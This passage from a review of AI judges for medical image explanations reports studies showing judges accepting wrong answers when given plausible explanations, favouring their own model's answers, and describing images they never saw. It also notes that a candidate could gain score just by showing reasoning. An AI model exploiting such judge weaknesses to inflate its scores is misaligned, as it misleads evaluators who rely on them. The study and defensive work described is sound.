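The untrained judges were therefore about as close to the physicians as the two groups were to each other, and the trained judge was closer. Its training data came from responses by twelve other models, but because the data were split by model, it may have seen the same cases and items during training. Its advantage could be smaller on new cases.

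The scores differed despite similar agreement. GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the items as met, while the physician groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%. When GPT-5.1 and the trained judge each scored all eleven models, both ranked GPT-5.2 first, but they agreed on only two of the top three.

The physicians disagreed most about advice that a response only implied, especially emergency thresholds, limits on medication, follow-up plans and the points at which a diagnosis would change. In one case, a patient with diabetes had chest tightness, near-fainting and high blood pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a plausible overview with the main warning signs, but macro-F1 between the groups on its response was only 0.25, compared with 0.92 on Grok 4.1 Fast's response. Many of the disputed items for Claude's response required explicit instructions, such as a warning not to change medication without advice.

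Items like these may require more than doctors normally write. Physicians answered 285 of the cases, and a separate group found that their answers met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 items, so Zheng and colleagues set the threshold for credit at 10. An answer may therefore score low only because it is as brief as a doctor's.

The same problem could arise with the pneumothorax rubric. An explanation that includes "no signs of tension" implies that the windpipe is central without stating it. One physician might accept this for the windpipe item and another might not, and a judge told to be strict would probably reject it. The rubric's author can prevent the dispute by wording the item as "states or clearly implies that the windpipe is not shifted".

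## Whether the judge uses the image

Adding the X-ray to the judge's prompt gives the judge access to the image, but doesn't ensure that it checks for the rib fracture. The judge must also be able to tell a broken rib from an intact one, and its score must reflect what it finds in the image. Some judges describe an image correctly when asked about it, but still score an explanation by how convincing the text sounds.

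### Image reliance

Image reliance measures how much a judge's accuracy depends on having the image:

image reliance = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

Accuracy is usually the share of the judge's decisions that match human decisions. A judge that is 80% accurate with the image and 60% accurate without it has an image reliance of 20 percentage points.

Low image reliance can mean that the judge did not need the image or that it failed to use it. For example, a judge that can read in the reference that the windpipe is not shifted can reject statement 3 of the pneumothorax explanation without the X-ray, so adding the X-ray changes nothing. A judge that ignores the X-ray also has an image reliance of zero. Accuracy helps to distinguish these cases. If it is already high without the image, the text was probably enough. If it is mediocre both with and without the image, the judge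 could not read the image or did not use it.

Images can also help a model on some questions and hurt it on others, leaving its overall accuracy almost unchanged. In *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, images raised the accuracy of one small model, Hulu-Med 4B, by only 0.3 points. But the model got 8.3% of the questions right only with the image, and another 8.0% right only without it. These changes do not prove that a model reads images well, since the medical models in the test scored no better than chance when the answer options appeared only inside the image.

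### Judges that prefer the fuller answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* is the most detailed study of how much judges rely on images, though it uses everyday images. Judges saw a question, an image and two answers, and had to choose the answer humans preferred. The pairs came from two general test sets, MLLM-as-a-Judge (by Chen and colleagues) and VL-RewardBench, whose 1,247 pairs were selected to be difficult. The researchers corrected human labels they considered wrong.

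The images barely improved accuracy. GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it on the first set, and 61.1% and 57.9% on the second. Across six models, the largest gain from adding the image was 2.9 points on the first set and 4.0 on the second. Two models did slightly better on the first set without the image. Accuracy without the image was low enough to show that the text could not settle most of the difficult cases.

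To find out what the judges were going by, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair, meaning the more helpful, relevant, deep and detailed one. GPT-4o did not see the image and was told to ignore correctness. Its choices matched those of human annotators in 91% and 94% of the pairs checked from the two sets. The researchers then separated the pairs in which humans preferred the more informative answer from those in which they preferred the less informative one, which they treat as cases where the extra detail was wrong. These are the judges' accuracies on MLLM-as-a-Judge:

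| Judge | More informative answer is right | More informative answer is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

The study calls this difference informativeness bias. When the fuller answer was wrong, every judge in the table was right less than half the time. Overall accuracy hides this problem because the fuller answer was right in about 68% of the pairs. A rule that always chose it would have scored slightly higher than any of the judges did with the standard prompt.

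Failure to perceive the image does not fully explain the judges' errors. In one example, the question was about the name of a park. One answer said that the name was not visible, and the other gave a name and claimed that it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image did not show a name. The study gives examples of this but does not measure how often judges contradict their own answers.

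Length does not fully explain the bias either. The researchers had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordy phrasing, without adding information, and kept only the pairs whose lengths then differed by at most five words. GPT-4o's bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 points to 44.6, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's fell from 40.6 to 33.7. Telling a judge to ignore length would therefore leave most of the bias in place.

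A judge with this bias toward detail could easily choose the pneumothorax candidate over the shorter explanation, even though the candidate's advice is dangerous.

### BIRCH

The same study proposes a remedy called BIRCH, which makes the judge check the details before it chooses:

1. The judge corrects each answer against the image. It fixes errors and removes unsupported claims, with an explanation. In one example it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model cannot be confirmed.
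2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses between them.

The judge does the first two steps in a single call, so the method needs one extra call and takes about twice as long. For the two pneumothorax explanations, a good anchor would describe the pleural line, the absent lung markings, a central windpipe and the rib fracture. The judge could then credit the original candidate for the fracture and penalise it for the windpipe.

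A simpler method, in which the judge writes its own answer and uses it as the reference, worked less well. GPT-4o improved from 26.3% to 31.8% when the fuller answer was wrong, but fell from 85.3% to 80.7% when the fuller answer was right, because it had started to reject true details that its own answer omitted. A judge with an incomplete expert reference might reject the rib fracture for the same reason. BIRCH avoids this problem because its anchor starts from the candidates' own claims.

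With BIRCH, accuracy rose for all eight judges on both test sets, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. GPT-4o improved from 66.5% to 75.8% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.1% to 67.0% on VL-RewardBench. The weakest vision models gained the least. When the fuller answer was wrong, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still below chance. The judge sometimes copied an error into the anchor, and sometimes wrote a correct anchor but still chose the wrong answer.

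*MJ1* (2026) uses a related method in which the judge describes the images first and then checks each response's claims against that description, because the judge's attention to an image fades as it writes. The order may matter in medicine because a description written before the judge considers the claims could easily leave out the windpipe. In the BIRCH experiments, adding a general caption of the image made little difference.

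These results may not carry over to medical explanations. The images were mostly everyday ones, the judges chose between two answers instead of scoring each separately, and newer models have replaced all the judges tested. BIRCH also depends on the judge's ability to correct a false claim by looking at the image, which is harder with a subtle fracture than with an aeroplane.

### Medical judges with and without the image

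Few studies compare the same medical judge with and without the image. One test, JUPE, made this comparison with blank images and found that images help judges.

In *MedGEN-Bench*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) varied the reference instead. Their test covers medical questions, image editing and image generation. The judge, the medical vision-language model Lingshu-32B, scores each output from 1 to 5, once with the reference and once without. It receives the input image both times, whereas judges in the MORQA comparison received either references or photographs.

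On the medical questions, scores averaged 0.33 points higher without the reference. The difference was about 0.5 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 0.06 for RadFM, a much weaker model. Yang and colleagues suggest that plausible answers get more credit when the judge cannot see that they disagree with the reference. If so, the judge did not catch those errors from the image. But when it had the reference, the judge may also have marked down correct answers that differed from it, as it might with the rib fracture.

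Clinicians' ratings could show which scores are better. Three clinicians rated 1,000 cases, and the judge's overall score differed from theirs by 0.95 points on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.60. However, the published comparison does not break these figures down by setting. No setting gave the judge the reference without the image, so the test also cannot show what the image adds once the judge has a reference.

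Yang and colleagues also changed the images in a sample of 1,000 cases. The table shows how far the judge's scores fell, without a reference, on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Replacement image | Anatomical accuracy | Accuracy of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.34 | 2.10 |
| Unrelated | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Same type of scan | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The judge's scores fell sharply with a blank image but only slightly with a different image of the same type. If the outputs being judged stayed the same, the small drop is worrying, because a description of one patient's scan should often be wrong for another's. But it is unclear from the description of the test whether the models being judged answered again with the new image. If they did, their new answers may have fit that image, and the small drop would not be the judge's fault.

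Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) test more directly whether models use the image in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. In one task, which closely resembles judging, the model reads a sentence from a report and decides whether it describes the X-ray. Of the 696 sentences, 576 contained a planted error. Two general models that received the image, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-VL-32B, were about 29 percentage points more accurate than a medical model that received only the text.

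That advantage came almost entirely from rejecting sentences more often. Since 83% of the sentences were wrong, a model could score well by rejecting nearly everything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging a model's accuracy on correct sentences with its accuracy on wrong ones. By that measure, the two models given the image led by only 0.9 and 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The comparison is imperfect because the text-only judge was a different model and declined to answer 251 of the questions. All the models were open, and the strongest commercial models might do better.

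### Findings described without an image

Models can describe images they were never given, so a judge that receives no image might check statements against an X-ray it has invented. To measure how often models invent images, Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subject areas and left the images out. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases on average. When the researchers added instructions of the kind often used in tests, most models did so 90–100% of the time.

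The medical images that models invented tended to show disease. Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions, such as heart attacks and melanoma, when repeatedly asked to diagnose images that did not exist. A judge with the same bias toward disease might accept an invented fracture in an explanation of an X-ray. Asadi and colleagues tested models that answer questions, so it is unknown how often judges do this. The risk is practical, though, because an image can fail to upload without anyone noticing, and the judge may still return a full set of scores.

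A model can also easily produce convincing text about an image it has not seen. The researchers trained a small text-only model on a large set of chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones, and a judge that scored on style and plausibility would have no basis for marking those down.

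### When the text is enough

A text-only judge with a good reference only has to recognise a contradiction to reject statement 3. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026), text-only models scored the same statement for two patients, one whose report supported it and one whose report contradicted it. Five general-purpose language models scored the statement higher for the patient whose report supported it in 88–93% of the pairs from the main collection, where guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough to be useful, but not to leave every dangerous statement unchecked.

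A judge needs the image to check statement 4, the rib fracture, because the reference omits it. A text-only judge also cannot catch the shorter explanation's failure to report the fracture, because neither that explanation nor the reference mentions it. Schwartz and colleagues make the general point that reference-based scoring cannot use evidence in the image that is absent from both texts.

A judge given both the reference and the image may rely on the reference and neglect the image. In *ModaLens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) asked a medical model, MedGemma-27B, 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays. They then replaced each X-ray with one from another study, usually of the same patient, and repeated the questions. The model changed 20.9% of its answers when the prompt contained no radiology report, but only 4.3% when it contained the original report.

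Three other models showed the same pattern. In a smaller version of the test, warning MedGemma that the report might be wrong made almost no difference. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues took the correct answers from reports, so their results do not show how often the model should have relied on the image instead. They also tested question-answering models, not judges. Still, a judge that treated its reference this way would be least likely to use the X-ray in cases like the rib fracture, where the reference is incomplete.

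Separating the two tasks may be safer. One call compares the explanation with the reference and lists the statements that the reference does not settle. A second call receives the X-ray and those statements, without the reference, and decides whether each is true. The judge in the second call must be able to find a rib fracture, which the designer can test by asking it directly about X-rays with known answers. On a balanced set of 200 chest X-ray questions, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems tested by Lotfinia and colleagues scored between 50% and 73%. If the judge scores in the same range as those systems, a clinician should still check any unsettled statement that could change treatment.

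### Checks to run on a judge

A developer can test a judge by changing only the image and keeping the explanation, reference and instructions the same. In the pneumothorax case, a judge that reads the X-ray correctly should respond as follows:

| Image given to the judge | Verdicts that should change | Verdicts that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any that depend on the image become "cannot verify" | Any that the reference settles |
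| Another patient's normal X-ray | Pleural line, absent markings and rib fracture become false | Shifted windpipe and tension pneumothorax stay false |
| Another patient's X-ray with the same findings | None | All |
| The same X-ray, mirrored | "Right pneumothorax" becomes false | All five supporting statements |

These verdicts assume the judge is told to trust the image when it conflicts with the reference. Repeating the swaps without the reference is worthwhile because a judge may follow the reference even when told not to.

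The simplest way to check whether a judge uses the image is to remove it, but the result depends on what the judge is told. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it generally answered fewer questions correctly than when they left the image out without comment. Leaving the image out without comment shows how well the judge can do from the text alone and whether it notices that the image is missing.

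A large drop with a blank image does not prove that the judge reads X-rays. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-rays with a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B usually replied that it could not answer because the image did not show a chest. Noticing a cat takes much less skill than finding a fracture, so substituting another patient's X-ray is a harder test.

The image swap needs two versions, one in which the correct answer changes and one in which it stays the same. Three of the models that Lotfinia and colleagues tested changed 48–54% of their correct answers when the new X-ray called for the opposite answer, and 22–26% when it did not. These models were using the image, but not reliably. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% and 13.6%, which are nearly the same rate. The first version alone would have suggested that it was using the image a little.

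Mirroring the image is a suitable test for statements about the left or right side. *MedVIGIL* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes mirrored images in a set of 300 cases supervised by radiologists, and reverses the correct answer only where the side matters. A mirrored chest X-ray also puts the heart on the wrong side and reverses any letters on the film, so a judge that reports that the image looks reversed has not failed the test. *MedVIGIL* also hides the part of the image that a question depends on. In one example, a model still gave a measurement for a left pneumothorax when the relevant area was no longer visible.

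Each of a judge's inputs needs its own test. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues gave most of their checkers a radiology report and a passage from a medical reference work. Every checker that received the passage did worse when the researchers removed or replaced it, as expected if the checker used it. But one of these checkers was a simple word-matching program that never received the report. Similarly, a judge can react to every change in its reference while ignoring the X-ray.

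## How a plausible explanation shifts the verdict

An explanation sent to a judge is also an argument for accepting the answer. In the pneumothorax example, the candidate answer cites a shifted windpipe as evidence of tension. If the judge doesn't check the windpipe on the X-ray, the wrong diagnosis will look better supported than it would with no explanation.

A judge can reasonably give an explanation some weight, because sound reasoning is evidence that an answer is right and faulty reasoning can reveal a mistake. A judge that used explanations well would accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The risk is that explanations lead a judge to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

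### The JUPE experiment

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces JUPE, a test of which of these happens. A judge sees the same image, question and answer several times, and only the explanation changes. In the tests of informativeness bias, by contrast, judges chose between two answers with different content.

JUPE has 250 questions from six existing collections: two of medical images, two of charts and two of pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. The researchers first removed questions that GPT-5.4 got wrong or flagged as unclear or mislabelled. GPT-5.4 mini answered the 180 questions in the main set, getting 96 wrong and 84 right. The other 70 questions are easy, and it wrote deliberately wrong answers to them.

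In the main set, each answer appears with six kinds of accompanying text. The examples are invented and support the wrong answer "tension pneumothorax":

| Explanation | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – |
| Plain | A justification written after the answer | "The windpipe lies left of centre, so pressure must have built up on the right." |
| Chain of thought | The reasoning the model produced along with its answer | "There is a pleural line. The windpipe looks displaced. This suggests tension." |
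| Persuasive | That reasoning, rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques | "Any experienced radiologist would recognise this displaced windpipe." |
| Empty | General remarks that would suit any image | "The key visual elements support this conclusion." |
| Mismatched | Reasoning about a different image from the same field | "The liver is of normal size." |

Six commercial models from Google and OpenAI and eight smaller open models acted as judges. They had the image but no reference. Each judge was asked only whether the final answer was correct, and chose between "definitely incorrect", "probably incorrect", "probably correct" and "definitely correct". The first two count as rejection.

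These are the average rejection rates on the main set:

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Cai and colleagues use the term "plausibility capture" for the drop in how often judges reject wrong answers when a plausible explanation is added. Even confident verdicts changed. Of the wrong answers that a judge had called "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted 36–39% when they came with a plausible one, and called 23% "definitely correct". With the empty explanation, these figures were 10% and 7%, so ordinary variation between runs accounts for a small part of the change.

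Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than a plain justification. Explanations that used threats lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 15.2 points, and those dense with information lowered it by 14.4. Across the 41 techniques, the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the size of the effect, so telling a candidate model to write in a neutral tone is unlikely to help much.

An explanation made the judges more lenient only if it supported the particular answer. Empty remarks made them slightly stricter, and mismatched reasoning made them reject more than half of the right answers. The judges seem to have checked whether the explanation fitted the answer more carefully than whether it fitted the image. They did use the image, however, since replacing it with a blank one made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and explanation.

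Knowing the right answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On the 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93.2% correctly themselves and rejected 83.7% of the deliberately wrong answers. Persuasive explanations lowered the rejection rate to about 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 questions correctly, yet its rejection rate still fell by about 6 points.

Medical answers and their explanations often arrive as a single piece of text. When the researchers merged the two into one response, explanations raised six open judges' ratings of wrong answers by 20–23 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with about 14 points when the two were in separate fields. In another test, on everyday photographs, judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. A red box around the object named in the answer reduced this to 50.3%,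 even though it was the wrong object. A candidate that draws a box around a supposed fracture might gain credit in the same way.

### The medical questions

The medical part of the main set is small, with 47 wrong answers and 30 right ones. When the judges saw no explanation, they rejected 36.5% of the wrong answers. They rejected 27.1% with a plain explanation, 26.1% with a persuasive one and 25.1% with a chain of thought. They also rejected fewer of the right answers, down from 24.8% without an explanation to between 13% and 14% with one.

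Averaging the commercial and open judges separately gives a very different picture of the wrong answers:

| Judges | None | Plain | Chain of thought | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six commercial models | 31.2% | 34.1% | 30.5% | 30.9% |
| Eight open models | 40.4% | 21.8% | 21.0% | 22.6% |

In medicine, nearly all of the effect came from the open models. With a chain of thought, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 40.4% to 8.5%, while GPT-5.4 fell from 27.7% to 25.5%, a difference of one answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 59.6% to 74.5% with a plain explanation, which raised the commercial average, but the other five commercial models changed little as a group.

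This is only mildly reassuring. The commercial judges accepted more than two thirds of the wrong medical answers before seeing any explanation, so their accuracy had less room to fall. GPT-5.4 mini, the most lenient of them, was also judging its own answers.

### Discriminability and the acceptance threshold

A judge can accept a wrong answer because it can't distinguish wrong answers from right ones, or because its threshold for accepting any answer is too low. Signal detection theory separates these two problems.

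The theory assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of some strength. Right answers give stronger impressions than wrong ones on average, but the two groups overlap, forming two bell curves of equal width. The judge's discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The judge accepts any answer whose impression is stronger than the acceptance threshold, which the theory calls the criterion, *c*. This threshold is measured from the midpoint between the peaks, so in JUPE a threshold of zero favours neither verdict and a negative one is lenient.

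Nobody can observe the impressions, but the two rejection rates are enough to calculate both quantities. If the midpoint is at zero, the wrong answers peak at −*d′*/2 and the right answers at +*d′*/2. The judge rejects whatever lies to the left of *c*. A standard function, *z*, turns the share of a bell curve that lies to the left of a point into the point's distance from the peak. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(16%) is about −1. This gives two equations:

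*z*(share of wrong answers rejected) = *c* + *d′*/2

*z*(share of right answers rejected) = *c* − *d′*/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives *d′*, and averaging them gives *c*. With JUPE's mean rates:

| | No explanation | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% (*z* = −0.192) | 28.6% (*z* = −0.565) |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% (*z* = −0.729) | 11.7% (*z* = −1.190) |
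| Discriminability | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Acceptance threshold | −0.46 | −0.88 |

The judges' threshold moved a long way towards acceptance, making them more lenient, while their discriminability stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Cai and colleagues calculated the threshold and discriminability for each judge and then averaged them, so their figures differ a little. With a chain of thought, the threshold fell by 0.45 and discriminability rose by 0.09. The 95% interval for the change in discriminability runs from −0.10 to +0.31, so the true effect could be a small loss or a useful gain.

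The threshold moved towards acceptance in twelve of the fourteen judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter with any explanation about the right image, including an empty one, so the argument itself seems to have had little effect on it. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its discriminability rose by 0.50 with a plain explanation, but also by 0.29 with an empty one, which is hard to attribute to good use of the reasoning. On the everyday photographs, plain explanations lowered the share of wrong answers it rejected from 75.0% to 70.8%.

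The calculation can't show why a judge became more lenient, because two different causes would produce identical verdicts. The judge might be accepting answers on less evidence than before, or it might be applying the same standard while the explanation makes every answer look better.

A model's threshold also depends on its prompt and settings. *Represented but misread* (2026), which applies the same theory to language models, found that changing the order of the answer options moved the threshold by 0.78 on average but discriminability by only 0.16. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected both. A developer who changes the prompt or the settings therefore has to measure the threshold again.

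### Why overall accuracy hides the change

With a chain of thought, JUPE's judges accepted about 13 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 10 more of the 84 right ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%.

If 90% of the answers had been right and the rejection rates had stayed the same, accuracy would have risen from 73% to 82%, even though the judges were catching fewer errors.

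Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found a very similar effect in a text-only study, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. On a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of the candidate's answers were right. When the judge, Qwen3-8B, could also see the reasoning, its accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it began accepting 99% of all answers, including most of the wrong ones.

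The change matters more when a judge's verdicts serve as the candidate model's score. GPT-5.4 mini was right on 47% of JUPE's main questions. The judges accepted about 67% of its answers when they saw no explanation and about 79% when they saw a chain of thought. A model could therefore gain about 12 points just by showing its reasoning, and a correction based on answers without explanations would not remove that gain.

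### Remedies in the prompt

Cai and colleagues tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. Ten judges scored the main set with persuasive explanations. The thresholds below are calculated from the average rates:

| Added sentence | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% | −0.50 |
| None, with explanation | 24.4% | 11.3% | −0.95 |
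| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% | −0.79 |
| Work out your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | −0.86 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | −0.93 |
| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | −0.94 |
| Summarise the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | −0.94 |

The conservative instruction worked best, but it reversed only about a third of the shift. Warning the judge about the explanation had almost no effect. Discriminability stayed between 0.49 and 0.55, so even the better instructions mainly made the judges stricter. At a discriminability of about 0.5, a judge with the best possible threshold would be correct only about 60% of the time if right and wrong answers were equally common.

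The averages also hide large differences between judges, and an instruction that helps one judge may not help another. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection of wrong answers from 25.8% to 48.5%, which is higher than its rate without explanations, but also raised its rejection of right answers from 9.8% to 24.8%. The same instruction slightly lowered InternVL3.5-8B's rejection of wrong answers. Summarising first raised that rate for Qwen3-VL-8B from 15.7% to 31.1% but cut it for Gemma 3-27B from 28.7% to 19.9%.

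Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict was of doubtful benefit in JUPE. When six open judges reasoned step by step first, a plain explanation raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points instead of 14.1. But reasoning had already raised those ratings before the explanation was added, so the wrong answers ended up averaging 73.4 out of 100 instead of 69.6. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a text-only study, found that a judge that reasoned first was better at resisting several other biases, including a preference for longer answers. JUPE ran the commercial judges only at their lowest available reasoning setting, so it did not test whether stronger settings would help.

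### Whether an expert reference removes the effect

JUPE's judges had no expert reference, which is its main limitation as a guide to judging medical explanations. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a reference, so the evidence is indirect.

The closest test uses only text and concerns restaurant recommendations. In *Beyond Accuracy: How Procedural Traces Shift the Decision Criterion of LLM Overseers*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check recommendations against a user's requirements. Each wrong recommendation failed exactly one requirement, and the prompt always included a customer review that revealed the problem. The recommendation came with no account of how the assistant had reached it, a short account, a detailed one, or a detailed one with the false claim that the assistant had checked the failed requirement.

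When the evidence was clearly visible, a convincing explanation did not stop the models from catching wrong recommendations. They caught 99.3% with no explanation and 100% with the most detailed one. In 98% of these cases, they also named the requirement that the recommendation violated.

Longer accounts caused the opposite problem, making models reject correct recommendations. In the most susceptible model, the rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts became more detailed. Many of these rejections occurred because the reviews did not name the restaurant they described. Labelling the reviews helped, but some models still treated claims they couldn't confirm as wrong. Two Claude Opus models barely changed.

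If these results carry over, a reference would help keep a plausible explanation from misleading the judge wherever the reference contradicts the candidate, as it does on the windpipe. When the reference omits a true finding, such as the rib fracture, a longer explanation might instead give more claims to reject to a judge that tends to reject findings missing from the reference.

The judge must also follow the reference, but Lee and colleagues showed that some judges override a reference that conflicts with the answer they would give without it. A fluent explanation that supports the judge's own wrong answer could make this more likely, though their experiment did not vary the explanation.

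When the reference doesn't cover a point, the judge is in a position similar to JUPE's, and its verdict then depends heavily on who wrote the explanation. A capable judge may catch a weak model's mistakes but still accept a strong model's. Tu and colleagues had judges assess short factual answers without a reference. Seeing reasoning written by Qwen3-8B reduced the share of wrong answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted from 29% to 8%. Reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 increased that share from 12% to 63%, and increased GPT-4o's from 17% to 87%.

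Judges also have trouble assessing the reasoning itself. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected text-only reasoning about 40 real clinical cases, and two physicians labelled its 305 segments. Without a reference, the model judges caught only 4–41% of the segments that the physicians considered problematic. The labels were strict, since hedged and partly true segments counted as problematic. The low rates are consistent with lenient judging, but the study had no version without reasoning, so it can't show that the explanations caused the leniency.

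Their alternative resembles the premise-tracing method of Mukherjee and colleagues. The model only labels whether earlier segments support a later one, and a program works out the verdict from those labels. This was more reliable than asking a judge for the verdict directly, but it checks only whether claims are supported within the text, not whether they are true.

A safer design shows the judge the candidate's argument only when the decision requires it. To score the diagnosis, the developer can send the judge only the final answer and the reference. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a weaker version, in which the judge sees the whole response but is told to disregard the reasoning. To score the explanation, the developer can first ask the judge neutral questions about the image, such as "Where is the windpipe?", and show it the candidate's statements only after it has answered. This resembles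 the instruction to answer first, which helped only modestly in JUPE, but here the judge would record its answer on each finding before seeing the argument.

A developer can also run the missing experiment on a small scale by having the model judge a set of right and wrong answers, each with and without its explanation, and with and without the reference. The developer should report rejection rates for right and wrong answers separately, as Cai and colleagues recommend.

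## Favouring related models, order, length and other sources of inconsistency

An explanation's score can change even when its content and argument stay the same. It may depend on which model wrote the text, where the text appears in the prompt, how many words it uses, which judge scores it, and chance. A simple experiment can isolate each effect:

| Effect | What the test changes | What stays the same | Sign of a problem |
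|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | The model that wrote the explanation | Quality | The judge scores its own model's text higher |
| Order | Which of two explanations comes first | Both explanations | The judge picks a different winner |
| Length | The number of words | The content | The longer version scores higher |
| Severity | The judge | The explanations | One judge gives lower scores throughout |
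| Instability | Nothing | The whole prompt | The score varies from run to run |

The order test is the easiest because a developer only has to send the two pneumothorax explanations to the judge twice, once in each order. The length test needs more care because the longer version must not add information. "A pleural line is visible" can become "On close inspection of the image, a pleural line can be seen", but not "A pleural line is visible on the right". Self-preference is the hardest to test because it requires two explanations of equal quality from different models.

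Averaging repeated runs reduces instability, which is random error, but doesn't remove the other effects, which are biases. Suppose clinicians would give the pneumothorax candidate 2 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination, while a judge overrates it by 0.8 on average, with single runs typically 0.6 away from the judge's average score. Averaging divides random error by the square root of the number of runs, so nine runs cut the 0.6 to 0.2, but the average score is still near 2.8. Order bias is a partial exception, because if the developer shuffles the order on every run, it favours each explanation about equally often and mostly averages out.

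### When a model deserves its own high marks

A judge that prefers its own model's answers may be right if those answers are the best. In the MORQA comparison, GPT-4o's high scores for its own text looked suspicious only because human experts had preferred the clinicians' answers. Telling self-preference from good judgment requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used other models as that measure. In this text-only study, eight models answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in practice. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. The main measure compares the ranks that one answer received:

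rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

A positive result means that the model placed its own answer closer to first than the others did. Four of the eight judges show why the measure matters. The two columns of average ranks follow from the published win rates and rank biases:

| Judge | Share of rival answers it ranked below its own | Own answers' average rank: itself | Own answers' average rank: others | Rank bias | Score bias (0–5 scale) |
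|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them best. GPT-5.6 Sol placed its own answers nearly three places higher than the other judges did, who put them in the middle. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but ranked them much higher. It probably scores harshly in general and also favours itself, and scores alone would not have revealed the favouritism.

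All eight judges had a positive rank bias, averaging 1.22 places. The average was 1.26 on a smaller sample without the scoring criteria, and showing the models' names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, so hiding names does little to reduce self-preference. The two OpenAI judges had the largest biases, which is a concern because most healthcare studies use OpenAI models as judges.

The judgements of seven other models do not measure clinical quality. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have been right about some of its own answers and the other judges wrong. A more likely explanation is that a model applies the same standards when judging answers as when writing them.

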